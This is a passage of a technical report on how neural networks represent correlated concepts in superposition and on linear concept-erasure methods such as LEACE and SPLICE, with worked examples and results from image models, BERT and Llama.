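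### Which arrangement to expect

| | Filtering | Constructive interference |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations | Weak, or only within small groups | Widespread, from a few common factors |
| Dimensions (12-feature test) | 6 to 10 | Fewer than 6 |
| Weight decay | Little or none | Stronger |
| Sum of squared weights | About the number of concepts | About the number of dimensions |
| Concepts that appear together | Orthogonal where there is room | Overlapping |

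The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In the 2022 experiments, each correlated pair varied independently of the other pairs, so a few common factors could not account for most of the variation. The researchers also drew the strengths of the two partners in a pair separately, so the difference between them varied noticeably, and merging the partners lost that difference. In text, a few hundred dimensions can capture a large share of what thousands of words have in common. This effect is stronger in longer passages, where Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder could reproduce more of the network's output.

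How often concepts occur also affects their arrangement, and one network can use both arrangements. As Prieto and colleagues added dimensions, the months became orthogonal while the rarer Roman numerals still overlapped in numerical order. They have no complete theory of when each arrangement occurs.

### Whether the arrangements recur

Yao and colleagues pointed out that the angles between directions describe only one set of weights unless they recur across training runs. Correlated data can make them recur. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress an input and then output the class for which the input contained the most evidence. For each kind of data, they trained ten networks from different random starting weights. They calculated the cosines between the class directions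 in each network, then measured how strongly these cosines correlated between the two networks in each of the 45 possible pairs.

| Correlations in the data | Similarity between networks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17 to 0.18 |
| Within pairs of classes | 0.25 to 0.47 |
| Among all classes, in a cycle | 0.80 to 0.92 |

Pairwise correlation made the paired directions orthogonal, as in the 2022 experiments, but did little to constrain the other angles. Cyclic correlation fixed the order of all the classes. These differences affected the networks' behaviour. Small input changes that caused errors in one network also caused errors in another 98 per cent of the time with cyclic correlations, and 5 per cent with none.

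The researchers also found recurring arrangements in image classifiers, with "cat" near "dog", even though each picture had only one label. The overlap came from classes looking alike. When they started from a network already trained on millions of other pictures, accuracy was close to 100 per cent, and the classes were about equally far apart, in an order that varied between runs. The pattern of overlap can therefore reflect which classes a particular network confuses. In a more accurate network with fewer dimensions than classes, the directions still overlap, but the overlap no longer reflects which classes look alike.

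### Structural and incidental interference

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of interference between features that share dimensions. Interference is incidental when unrelated features share dimensions to save space. "Marine biology" and "abstract algebra" might do so because they rarely appear together. Interference is structural when the shared dimensions represent a relationship between the features, such as the order of the days of the week.

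Their example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. A list of five separate vectors hides this grouping. To recover it, Ivanov and colleagues compute the matrix

F = a₁a₁ᵀ + … + a_ma_mᵀ,

which stays the same if someone lists the features in a different order. Its eigenspaces are sets of directions that F stretches by the same factor, and different eigenspaces are orthogonal. Here F stretches the plane by 1.5 and the line by 2. For any feature, one can then compute what share of its squared length lies in each eigenspace. Features that lie entirely in different eigenspaces cannot interfere. Ivanov and colleagues proved that in the toy networks of 2022, each feature settles into a single eigenspace once the features use all the available capacity.

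The method finds which features can interfere, but it can't show on its own whether their arrangement is structural or incidental. If "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" pointed in opposite directions, they would give the same factor of 2 as "heads" and "tails". To tell the cases apart, researchers have to look at which features appear together and what the model does with them.

### What orthogonalisation would discard

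Making concept vectors orthogonal can erase one of them. The rock, paper and scissors vectors add up to zero, so "scissors" is minus the sum of the other two. If a researcher keeps "rock", makes "paper" orthogonal to it, and then removes from "scissors" its projections onto "rock" and the new "paper", nothing is left of "scissors". If two vectors point in opposite directions, removing one's projection onto the other also leaves zero, even if the features are unrelated.

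With milder overlap, the vector remains but loses information. Making "Christmas" orthogonal to "December" in the Wikipedia network would set aᵢ·aⱼ to zero for that pair, so "December" would no longer contribute to the estimate for "Christmas". Making "Beatles" orthogonal to every related word would remove nearly everything the network uses to detect it. The network would reconstruct its input less well with the resulting vectors, even though they might look like purer versions of the concepts. When the overlap replaces a distinction that the network has no room to store, it is also a form of feature hedging, so it can cause errors on new combinations of concepts.

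Making a few chosen directions orthogonal doesn't remove superposition. Stevinson and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B, an open language model, has more than 128,000 vocabulary entries but only 4,096 dimensions. A researcher can make ten directions orthogonal to one another, but each will still overlap with thousands of others, and adjusting the ten may increase some of those overlaps.

In Elhage's and Prieto's toy autoencoders, the same vector writes and reads each concept, so any overlap between writing directions produces interference. A language model's later layers can use separate reading directions, which can cancel the interference without changing the writing directions. Language models are also trained to predict the next word, whereas the toy networks only reproduce their input. Prieto and colleagues did find the same clusters and circle of months in a small transformer, the type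 of network behind language models, but they had trained it to list the words that had already appeared. To find out whether a real language model relies on an overlap, researchers have to remove it and measure how the model's predictions change.

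## Whether learning should separate correlated concepts

A network may let correlated concepts overlap because it lacks room to represent them separately. Even when it has enough room, mixing them may help it fit its training data. Researchers who work on disentangled representations try to train networks in which each internal number stands for one concept, and they have studied when mixing helps. Their results are relevant to all three premises of the argument for forced orthogonality.

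### When mixing fits the data better

Height and foot length are correlated in people, but we can imagine either changing without the other. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, asked whether networks represent such factors separately. They studied variational autoencoders, which compress a picture into a short list of numbers, called latents, and rebuild the picture from them. These networks can generate new pictures from randomly drawn latents. Researchers choose the distribution for these draws, called the prior, before training, and usually choose one in which the latents are independent.

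Here, a model is disentangled if each latent depends on exactly one factor. Träuble and colleagues proved that if the prior makes the latents independent but the true factors are correlated, no disentangled model can reach the best possible likelihood, while some entangled model can. They also assume that a smooth, reversible map turns the distribution of the factors into the prior. A disentangled model falls short because independent latents that each control one factor produce pictures whose factors are independent too, so it can't match the correlations in the real pictures.

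Their proof covers continuous factors, but the same reasoning works for the eight photographs from earlier, of which three show a beard and a necktie, three show neither, and one shows each alone. A disentangled model would generate each of the four combinations a quarter of the time. Its average log-likelihood per photograph would fall short of the optimum by

2 × ⅜ × ln(⅜ ÷ ¼) + 2 × ⅛ × ln(⅛ ÷ ¼) ≈ 0.13.

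An entangled model can avoid this loss by using one latent for "beard" and another for "beard and necktie are both present or both absent". These latents are independent in the eight photographs, and together they determine whether there is a necktie.

If two normally distributed factors have correlation ρ, and a linear encoder must produce uncorrelated latents with equal variance, the cosine of the angle between the factors' writing directions is −ρ. The directions are orthogonal only if the factors are uncorrelated.

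Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models on artificial pictures with controlled correlations. In one dataset, they correlated an object's size with the viewing angle and scored how hard it was to separate the two factors in the latents. The score was 0.38 at the strongest correlation, compared with a median of 0.09 for uncorrelated pairs of factors. It fell to 0.13 at the weakest correlation and 0.08 with no correlation. The effect was smaller in two other datasets, with scores of 0.17 against 0.13 and 0.20 against 0.16. Typically, one latent changed both factors together, along the correlation, and another captured departures from it.

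The mixed latents still contained both factors. One model correctly rebuilt pictures with combinations of size and angle that were absent from its training data. A linear regression fitted to only 100 labelled pictures reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of pictures that differed in a single factor often separated the factors completely, even though the factors remained correlated across the pairs.

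These results count against the second premise of the argument for forced orthogonality, that measured overlap comes from the researcher's sample, because correlated training data can mix concepts in the model itself. But the theorem depends on the independent prior, and language models have no such prior on their activations.

### Independence and conditional independence

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) shows that even with labels for every factor, a network can't fully capture correlated concepts in statistically independent parts of its code. Suppose one part represents height and another represents foot length. Because height and foot length are correlated, a part that determines height also carries some information about foot length. If the two parts must be independent, at least one of them must therefore fail to determine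 its concept.

Funke and colleagues worked through an example with two factors that have a correlation of 0.8, each measured with some noise. The table treats the factors as height and foot length, in units of their standard deviations, and compares three ways of estimating height. The percentages are the share of variance each estimate explains when the correlation is 0.8, as in training, and when it drops to zero.

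| Training goal | Height estimate | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest error | 0.81 × height measurement + 0.14 × foot measurement | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Small error and independent estimates | 1.07 × height measurement − 0.46 × foot measurement | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Small error and conditionally independent estimates | Height measurement only | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Suppose two people's height measurements are both one standard deviation above average. One has feet one standard deviation longer than average, and the other has feet one standard deviation shorter. The first method estimates their heights as 0.95 and 0.67, because it uses long feet as evidence of height. The second estimates 0.61 and 1.53, because it has to cancel the correlation between the estimates and so lowers the height estimate of anyone with long feet. The third gives both people the same height estimate.

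Conditional independence means that among people of the same true height, the height estimate carries no information about the foot estimate. The third method satisfies this because the height measurement varies among those people only through its own noise. Its two estimates are still correlated across the whole population, as they should be, because height and foot length are correlated.

In this example, the two factors have orthogonal writing directions, one for each measurement. The reading directions are also orthogonal for the conditionally independent estimates, but they have a cosine of 0.34 for the estimates with the smallest error and −0.73 for the independent estimates. When concepts are correlated, orthogonal directions give correlated readings, so a cosine near zero is not a sign of statistical independence.

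Funke and colleagues apply conditional independence to networks by taking pictures that share a label, shuffling the parts of their codes among them, and training the encoder until a second network cannot distinguish shuffled codes from real ones. They tested this on CelebA portraits chosen so that "male" and "smiling" had a correlation of 0.8. An ordinary classifier misclassified 49 per cent of the rare unsmiling men, compared with 25 per cent for the conditional method.

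The method needs labels, and someone has to decide which correlations the network should ignore. Ignoring a correlation also lowers accuracy slightly while the correlation holds, here from 91.9 to 90.9 per cent. The result limits what we can conclude from the first premise, that the concepts can vary separately. A model can represent such concepts in separate parts, but the contents of those parts will be correlated whenever the concepts are.

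### Generalising to unseen combinations

The case for separation starts with training data, which contain only a small share of the possible combinations of concepts. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what a model's activations must look like for it to recognise familiar concepts in new combinations.

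In their set-up, a fixed network turns each picture into an activation, and linear classifiers trained on some of the combinations read the concepts from it. Uselis and colleagues require three things:

- Divisibility: the classifiers leave room for every combination of concepts.
- Transferability: classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations are right about all combinations.
- Stability: the classifiers give the same probabilities whichever permitted set they were trained on.

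The theorem covers yes/no concepts and classifiers trained by gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps that reduce the error. The permitted sets are either all sets containing one more than half of the combinations, or all sets made up of one combination and those that differ from it in a single concept. The three requirements hold if and only if every activation is a sum of one vector per concept and the step from "no" to "yes" for one concept is orthogonal to the step for any other.

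The earlier beard and necktie directions show how overlap causes problems. Let the activation be (0, 0) for neither attribute, (1, 0) for a beard, (0.6, 0.8) for a necktie and (1.6, 0.8) for both. With two concepts, any three of the four combinations form a permitted set. Gradient descent on such data approaches the boundary farthest from its nearest examples. For an activation (x, y), the resulting beard classifiers are as follows.

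| Combination left out of training | Classifier answers "beard" if | Answer for the missing combination |
|---|---|---|
| Both | x − 0.75y > 0.5 | Right |
| Neither | x − 0.75y > 0.5 | Right |
| Beard only | x > 1.1 | Wrong |
| Necktie only | x > 0.5 | Wrong |

If the two steps were (1, 0) and (0, 1), all four training sets would give the same rule, x > 0.5, and it would always be right.

But the classifiers here can generalise accurately without exact orthogonality. With steps of equal length, the errors appear only when the cosine is above 0.5. At a cosine of 0.3, all four classifiers label every combination correctly, but their boundaries differ, which violates stability. So the stability requirement forces the cosine to zero, and Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation that may hold only approximately. At a cosine of 0.6, the rule x − 0.75y > 0.5 still labels all four combinations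 correctly, but gradient descent doesn't find it from every training set.

The theorem does support the third premise of the argument for forced orthogonality, that later layers read a concept by plain projection. Under its conditions, each classifier's weights point along the concept's step, so the reading and writing directions are the same. The strength of the correlation between concepts doesn't matter, because the boundary that gradient descent approaches depends on which combinations occur, not on how often they occur.

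Uselis and colleagues tested how well a sum of one vector per concept describes the representations in existing image models. These included CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions, and DINO, which learns from pictures alone. In whitened coordinates, the sum explained 40 to 60 per cent of the variation that the classifiers could use, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. Changing different concepts moved the representation in nearly perpendicular directions, with an average cosine of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Their main datasets contain every combination of concept values equally often, so correlations in the sample cannot have mixed these vectors.

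Models that fitted the sum better were also more accurate on unseen combinations. But this comparison is about the sum, not the angles, so it is weak evidence that orthogonality itself helps. The theorem also assumes that the network stays fixed while the classifiers are retrained on different data, but in practice developers train the network once on a single dataset. A model with more concepts than dimensions also cannot make all the steps exactly orthogonal.

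### What gradient descent does to the angles

The causal inner product started from the observation that next-word prediction does not determine the angles between directions. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) that gradient descent still favours some angles over others.

Jiang and colleagues use a simplified model of language in which a graph records which yes/no concepts depend on each other. Each word stands for exactly one combination of all the concepts, and a context fixes some concepts and leaves the rest open. They call two concepts unrelated if the graph separates them. For two unrelated concepts, they prove that the difference between the vectors of two words that differ only in the first concept is orthogonal to the change in the context vector when the second concept goes from open to fixed.

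Suppose a context leaves both gender and royalty open, so that the next word could be "king", "queen", "man" or "woman". Changing the context to specify royalty rules out "man" and "woman" but leaves the odds of "queen" against "king" the same. Since those odds depend on the dot product of the context vector with the vector from "king" to "queen", the change in the context vector must be orthogonal to the vector from "king" to "queen".

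This reasoning holds even if gender and royalty are correlated. If most royals in the text are men, the odds of "queen" are low, but they are equally low in both contexts. The reasoning depends on the assumption that every word determines the value of every concept. This may be why Jiang and colleagues found nearly orthogonal directions in their simulations even for concepts that depended on each other.

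As with the causal inner product, this leaves the angle between the two word directions open. To close this gap, the word and context directions for the same concept must be parallel, and Jiang and colleagues hold gradient descent responsible for that. After a context that fixes the gender as male, the probability of "queen" should be zero. Training can only approach this by making the dot product of the word step u and the context step v ever larger. In the simplest version, the loss is L = exp(−u·v), and each training step with learning rate η makes the changes

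u → u + ηLv and v → v + ηLu.

Each step therefore multiplies the sum u + v by 1 + ηL and the difference u − v by 1 − ηL. The sum grows and the difference shrinks, so the two vectors turn toward each other. If they start at right angles with length 1 and η is 0.1, their cosine is 0.20 after one step and 0.35 after two. Jiang and colleagues prove that it approaches 1.

In simulations with three to seven concepts and one dimension per concept, word and context steps for the same concept had cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.99. However, the concepts were only mildly dependent, because Jiang and colleagues drew all the probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, which limits the correlation between two directly linked concepts to about 0.4.

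The match was much weaker in LLaMA-2. For pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, the average cosine between the context step and the corresponding word step was 0.042, compared with 0.011 for non-corresponding steps. Single sentence pairs are noisy, and directions computed from translated sentences aligned best with word directions for related languages. Still, an average cosine of 0.042 is far from the parallel directions that the theorem requires. Jiang and colleagues also warn that real words don't correspond one to one with combinations of concepts.

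A close match would support the second and third premises at the last layer, because the model's own directions would be orthogonal and plain projection would read them correctly. The LLaMA-2 results only slightly support either premise.

### Which combinations occur

In the network studied by Dorrell and colleagues, range independence is enough to keep even correlated variables in separate neurons. The network must reproduce its input variables exactly through linear maps, without negative neural activity, while minimizing energy, measured by squared activities and squared weights. Two collections of 40 photographs illustrate why combinations of the variables' extreme values matter so much.

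| | Both | Neither | Beard only | Necktie only | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | 19 | 19 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Second collection | 19 | 19 | 2 | 0 | 0.90 |

The collections differ in one photograph. Suppose each attribute has its own neuron, whose activity is 1 when the attribute is present and 0 otherwise. The average squared activity in the first collection is then (20 + 20)/40 = 1. In the second, it can be as low as 0.95 if the first neuron represents "no beard" instead.

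If a neuron for the difference, "beard minus necktie", replaces the beard neuron, the network can still recover the beard by adding the two neurons' activities. In the second collection, the difference is 0 in 38 photographs and 1 in the other two, so mixing the concepts cuts the total activity by nearly half, to (2 + 19)/40 ≈ 0.53.

In the first collection, the single photograph with only a necktie removes this advantage. Its difference is −1, which a neuron cannot represent, so the network has to add 1 to the difference neuron's activity for every photograph. The neuron's activity is then 1 for 38 photographs, 2 for one and 0 for one. The total is (38 + 4 + 20)/40 = 1.55, much higher than when the attributes are kept separate.

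The exact condition covers every possible mixture. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two variables, measured from their averages and with signs chosen so that the minimum is no further from the average than the maximum. The best network keeps them in separate neurons if and only if

(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂Cov(s₁, s₂) > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

for every pair of nonzero weights w₁ and w₂. For the difference neuron, the two sides are 0.55 and 0.50 in the first collection, so the condition holds, and −0.45 and 0.45 in the second, so it fails. The penalty on weights doesn't appear in the inequality, so its strength cannot change the verdict.

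When the two concepts use separate neurons, their writing directions are also orthogonal, because no entry is nonzero in both. With the difference neuron listed first, the mixed arrangement writes "beard" as (1, 0) and "necktie" as (−1, 1), which have a cosine of −0.71.

The result therefore requires a stronger first premise. Causal separability requires only that a necktie without a beard be possible, but the combination must also occur in the training data. Otherwise, training gives the network an incentive to mix the two concepts. Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, use a related idea in place of statistical independence. They swap some of the latents between two pictures and train the network so that the recombined latents still produce a realistic picture.

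Dorrell and colleagues found the same tendency in non-linear networks. Removing extreme combinations from the data made neurons mix the variables much more than adding correlations that left the full range in place, even when the statistical dependence was equally strong. In one task, a network had to report the position of a single lit pixel. Without the limits on energy and negative activity, this network did not separate the variables even when they were independent. It is uncertain whether the result applies to language models, because the activations that pass between their layers can be negative and training doesn't usually penalise the size of these activations.

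The 2021 disentanglement experiments by Träuble and colleagues also fit the pattern. They found the most mixing at the strongest correlation, where large objects at small viewing angles practically never occurred in the training data. They found little mixing at the weakest correlation, where such extreme mismatches were about a third as common as matching values. But mismatches became rarer as the correlation got stronger, so these experiments cannot show which of the two caused the mixing.

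## Erasing one concept when another is correlated with it

Employers may want a résumé-screening model to ignore gender, and one way is to remove information about gender from its activations. But gender and profession are correlated, so removing information about gender also removes information about profession. How much is lost depends on the correlation. This loss occurs even if the model writes the two concepts along orthogonal directions.

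### What linear erasure requires

Linear erasure transforms activations so that no linear classifier can predict the erased concept better than a constant guess. For a yes/no concept z, let r(h) be the transformed activation, m₁ its average with the concept, m₀ its average without it, and p the share of inputs with the concept. Then

Cov(r(h), z) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀),

so the covariance is zero exactly when the two averages are equal. Zero covariance is equivalent to linear erasure, for two reasons:

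- If the averages are equal, any linear score has the same average with and without the concept. Under a convex loss, such as squared error, replacing all the scores with their average never makes the predictions worse. A constant guess is therefore at least as good as the classifier.
- If the averages differ, the reading along m₁ − m₀ is correlated with the concept, so a regression on that reading has a smaller squared error than any constant.

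### From repeated projections to LEACE

An early method, iterative nullspace projection (2020), trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out the classifier's weight vector, and repeats until no linear classifier succeeds. It often needs many rounds because the weight vector can point in a different direction from the difference between the class averages. In the earlier example from Haufe and colleagues, two conditions differed by 3 units in channel 1, but the best classifier had weights proportional to (1, 2). Projecting out (1, 2) leaves a difference of 2.7 units. A second round removes that difference, but because the data has only two dimensions, it also removes everything else.

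*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* treats the task as a game. One side trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, and the other adjusts a projection to make the classifier fail. The projection may delete only a fixed number of dimensions. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) calls these two methods predictive erasure, in contrast to methods that set the covariance to zero directly.

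For a yes/no concept, the direct approach has to delete only one direction, the difference-in-means vector. The simplest version is the orthogonal projection h − (h·u)u from the start of the report, with u along that vector. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues found a version that changes the activations less, which they call least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, and describe in *LEACE* (2023). It has four steps:

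1. Measure the average activation μ, the covariance matrix Σ of the activations, and the covariance c between the activations and the concept.
2. Subtract μ from each activation and multiply by Σ^(−1/2). This whitens the data and turns c into Σ^(−1/2)c.
3. Subtract the projection onto that direction.
4. Multiply by Σ^(1/2) to undo the whitening, and add μ back.

For one yes/no concept, these steps amount to

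r(h) = h − (b·(h − μ))a.

Here a is the difference-in-means vector, and b is Σ^(−1)a, rescaled so that b·a = 1. This b is the reading direction of a least-squares probe. LEACE therefore measures the concept along b and subtracts it along a, which estimates the writing direction.

The whitening makes the average squared change as small as possible. Any projection that deletes only a has the same formula, with some b for which b·a = 1. Its average squared change is the variance of the reading b·h times the squared length of a, and choosing b proportional to Σ^(−1)a minimizes that variance.

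For example, beards and neckties have a correlation of 0.5 in the eight photographs from earlier. If the activation is (beard, necktie) without noise, then, as before, the difference-in-means vector for "beard" is a = (1, 0.5) and the least-squares probe is b = (1, 0).

| Photographs | Activation | After LEACE erases "beard" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 with both | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.75) |
| 3 with neither | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.25) |
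| 1 with only a beard | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.25) |
| 1 with only a necktie | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.25) |

The average is now (0.5, 0.5) both with and without a beard. The average squared change is 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the orthogonal projection.

### The cost of correlation

Suppose that two concepts are exactly linear in the activations, so that z₁ = b₁·h and z₂ = b₂·h apart from constants. Their covariances with the activations are Σb₁ and Σb₂, which whitening turns into Σ^(1/2)b₁ and Σ^(1/2)b₂. The dot product of these two vectors is b₁ᵀΣb₂, the covariance of z₁ and z₂, and their lengths are the standard deviations of z₁ and z₂. The cosine between them is therefore

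Cov(z₁, z₂) / (√Var(z₁) √Var(z₂)) = ρ,

the correlation between the concepts. The causal inner product gave a different result because it whitened the vocabulary's word vectors, whereas LEACE whitens activations from the dataset at hand.

Erasing z₁ deletes the first whitened direction, which removes a share ρ² of the second direction's squared length. A linear regression can therefore still predict 1 − ρ² of the variance in z₂, which is 75 per cent at a correlation of 0.5, 51 per cent at 0.7 and 19 per cent at 0.9.

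No other eraser can leave more of the variance in z₂ linearly predictable. After linear erasure, every linear reading must be uncorrelated with z₁. Correlations are cosines in a space with one dimension per photograph, so the reading is at right angles to z₁, and its squared cosine with z₂ can't exceed 1 − ρ². This limit doesn't depend on the angle between the writing directions. In the eight photographs those directions are orthogonal, and erasing "beard" still leaves only 75 per cent of the variance in "necktie" predictable.

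Erasure can reduce accuracy less than it reduces predictable variance. In the table, the second number is above 0.5 for everyone with a necktie and below 0.5 for everyone without one, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 can still identify every necktie. The same threshold classifies beards correctly in six of the eight photographs, since neckties and beards usually appear together. This is consistent with the definition of linear erasure, because accuracy is not a convex loss. A probe trained to minimise squared error would still output a constant for "beard".

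Linear erasure also holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. If the same eraser is applied to photographs in which all four combinations are equally common, the second number averages 0.25 with a beard and 0.75 without one, so a linear classifier can predict beards again. This happens because the eraser subtracts half a unit of "necktie" for every beard, which is the right amount only when the correlation is 0.5.

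### Kernel and range

A projection's kernel is the set of directions it deletes, and its range is the set of its possible outputs. A projection that erases a concept moves each activation along the kernel until it reaches the range. Two activations that differ only along the kernel end up at the same point, so the kernel determines which information is lost, while the range determines how the remaining information is represented.

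LEACE chooses the range that changes the activations least. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, proposed a different choice, which they call SPLICE and later papers call SPLINCE. It has the same kernel as LEACE, but its range includes the covariance between the activations and a second label that the user wants to keep. In symbols, the projection P must satisfy

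P Cov(h, z) = 0 and P Cov(h, y) = Cov(h, y),

where z is the erased concept and y is the label to keep. Of all projections that meet both conditions, SPLICE uses the one that changes the activations least. No such projection exists if the two covariances point along the same line.

The next table shows the results of applying three erasers to the eight photographs. The original necktie reading is the second number of the activation. A frozen model, which is not retrained, still uses that number after erasure.

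| Eraser | Vector b | Frozen necktie reading, apart from a constant | Covariance with "necktie" kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.8 × necktie − 0.4 × beard | 60% |
| LEACE | (1, 0) | 1 × necktie − 0.5 × beard | 75% |
| SPLICE | (1.33, −0.67) | 1.33 × necktie − 0.67 × beard | 100% |

All three readings are multiples of "necktie minus half of beard", so a refitted classifier makes the same predictions from each. Holsteg and colleagues proved more generally that if two projections have the same kernel, linear models refitted without regularisation make identical predictions, provided the loss has a unique minimum. SPLICE is therefore still subject to the 1 − ρ² limit. It keeps the full covariance by making the remaining signal larger, and the unwanted beard component grows with it.

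The range matters when nobody refits the later layers, because a weaker signal then has a weaker effect. It also matters when the refitting penalises large weights, since the classifier needs larger weights to make up for a weaker signal. The later layers of language models usually aren't refitted, because retraining is expensive.

### Professors and professions

Holsteg and colleagues tested the second case on Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies labelled by gender and profession. They trained BERT, an older language model, to recognise professors, erased gender from its last layer, and refitted the final classifier with a penalty on large weights. Half of the biographies described professors. In the training data, they varied how often "professor" coincided with "male" and "not professor" with "female", from 50 to 90 per cent. In the test data, gender and profession were uncorrelated.

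SPLICE's advantage over LEACE and the orthogonal projection grew with the correlation, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy for the worst combination of gender and profession. The differences disappeared when the penalty was very weak, as the theorem predicts. At 90 per cent agreement, the two labels have a correlation of 0.8, so at most 36 per cent of the variance in the professor label can remain linearly predictable in the training data. LEACE kept 7 per cent of the squared length of the activations' covariance with that label, and the orthogonal projection kept 0.1 per cent. These figures can fall below 36 per cent because they use ordinary lengths instead of whitened ones.

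Erasure reduced accuracy less in the full collection of 28 professions, where correlations are weaker. Without refitting, accuracy fell from 81.3 per cent to 81.1 with LEACE or SPLICE and to 78.4 with the orthogonal projection. However, erasure did little for fairness, as the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell only from 14.2 points to between 12.1 and 13.3.

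To test frozen models, the researchers gave a Llama model prompts such as "The plumber wanted that" and measured the odds that it would continue with "he" instead of "she". Each profession has a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber" and low for "nurse", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". The researchers fitted the erasers on 219 professions and tested them on 101 others, choosing prompts so that the two scores were uncorrelated.

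They erased the stereotype score from the last layer and set SPLICE to preserve that layer's covariance with the factual score. In the original Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59. All three erasers reduced this multiplier to about 0.8. The next table gives the corresponding multiplier for the factual score.

| Model | Original | Orthogonal projection | LEACE | SPLICE |
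|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

### Whether a stronger effect counts as preservation

SPLICE raised the factual multiplier well above its original value in both Llama 2 models. Holsteg and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted a model that relies on facts instead of stereotypes. But SPLICE preserves a covariance in the training data, which is different from preserving how strongly the model responds to facts.

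A simple model shows why the two come apart. Suppose the log-odds of "he" are a weighted sum of the two scores, with weights β_s for stereotypes and β_f for facts. The scores have equal variance and a correlation ρ in the training data. Some of the original covariance with the factual score then comes from stereotypes, in proportion to ρβ_s. After erasure, facts must account for all of it. If the log-odds remain a weighted sum of the two scores, the new factual weight is

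(β_f + ρβ_s) / (1 − ρ²),

and the new stereotype weight is −ρ times that. With a positive correlation, the factual weight has to rise and the stereotype weight becomes negative. A correlation of only 0.1 would turn the factual multiplier of 15.71 into 18.4 and the stereotype multiplier of 3.59 into 0.75. The measured stereotype multiplier of 0.79 after SPLICE is also below 1, which means that a profession stereotyped as male made "he" slightly less likely.

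So if the aim is to leave the model's use of facts unchanged, the rise does not count as preservation. By that standard, LEACE did better in both Llama 2 models because its multipliers were closer to the originals. SPLICE did better in Llama 3 8B, where all three erasers weakened the factual effect.

### Erasing from several layers

SPLICE becomes less predictable when it is also applied to earlier layers. In Llama 2 7B, Holsteg and colleagues fitted an eraser at one layer, applied it, and then fitted the next. The factual multiplier, originally 15.71, was 37.94 when they did this in the last three layers, 15.09 in the last five and 78.17 in the last nine. LEACE can also overshoot the original value, giving 26.12 in the last nine layers.

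Holsteg and colleagues also tested SPLICE on WinoBias, a dataset of sentences with two professions and a pronoun. The model has to say which profession the pronoun refers to. Half of the sentences follow gender stereotypes and half go against them. When the researchers erased this distinction from the last layer, SPLICE improved accuracy more than the other erasers in two of three Llama models. But Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell as they applied SPLICE to more layers.

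Holsteg and colleagues suspect that SPLICE did poorly because it had to preserve covariance with 40 profession labels at once. It limits changes to the activations only after meeting that requirement, so it can distort them badly. Covariance with a label also does not identify the directions that later layers use. The researchers suggest that future erasers for middle layers preserve those directions rather than covariance with labels.

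### Erasing a concept within groups

Linear erasure may also be the wrong goal when concepts are correlated. After LEACE, the second number for a photograph of someone wearing a necktie is 0.75 if the person has a beard and 1.25 if they don't. Anyone who knows who is wearing a necktie can therefore still use that number to tell who has a beard.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this problem is unavoidable. Suppose a linear reading is higher by g, on average, for people with neckties than for people without them, and that within each group its average is the same for people with and without beards. Since 75 per cent of bearded people wear neckties and 25 per cent of the others do, the average reading differs by (0.75 − 0.25)g between people with and without beards. Linear erasure of beards requires this difference to be zero, so g must be zero. An eraser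 that keeps a linear necktie signal, as SPLICE does by design, must therefore leave information about beards within at least one of the necktie groups.

He and colleagues therefore propose a version of LEACE that removes only the average differences within each group. In the photographs, it deletes the direction (1, 0), which is the writing direction for "beard", and leaves the necktie reading unchanged. Beards can then be predicted only as well as neckties predict them. This suits someone who wants to remove the beard's own contribution to the activation, but it does not remove every linear trace of the beard.

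They tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays, treating a collapsed lung as the diagnosis to keep and the presence of a chest tube as the private information to erase. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes, so 88 per cent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of the others. After LEACE, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The erasure looked successful because a classifier that saw only the activations detected tubes less well than one that saw only the diagnosis would have. The new version recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear probes had lost under LEACE, and its leakage among patients with the same diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's.

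He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of CelebA attributes in four image models. They used measurements made before erasure to predict the loss LEACE would cause for each pair, and the predictions tracked the losses they observed. The new version helped mainly with strongly associated pairs.

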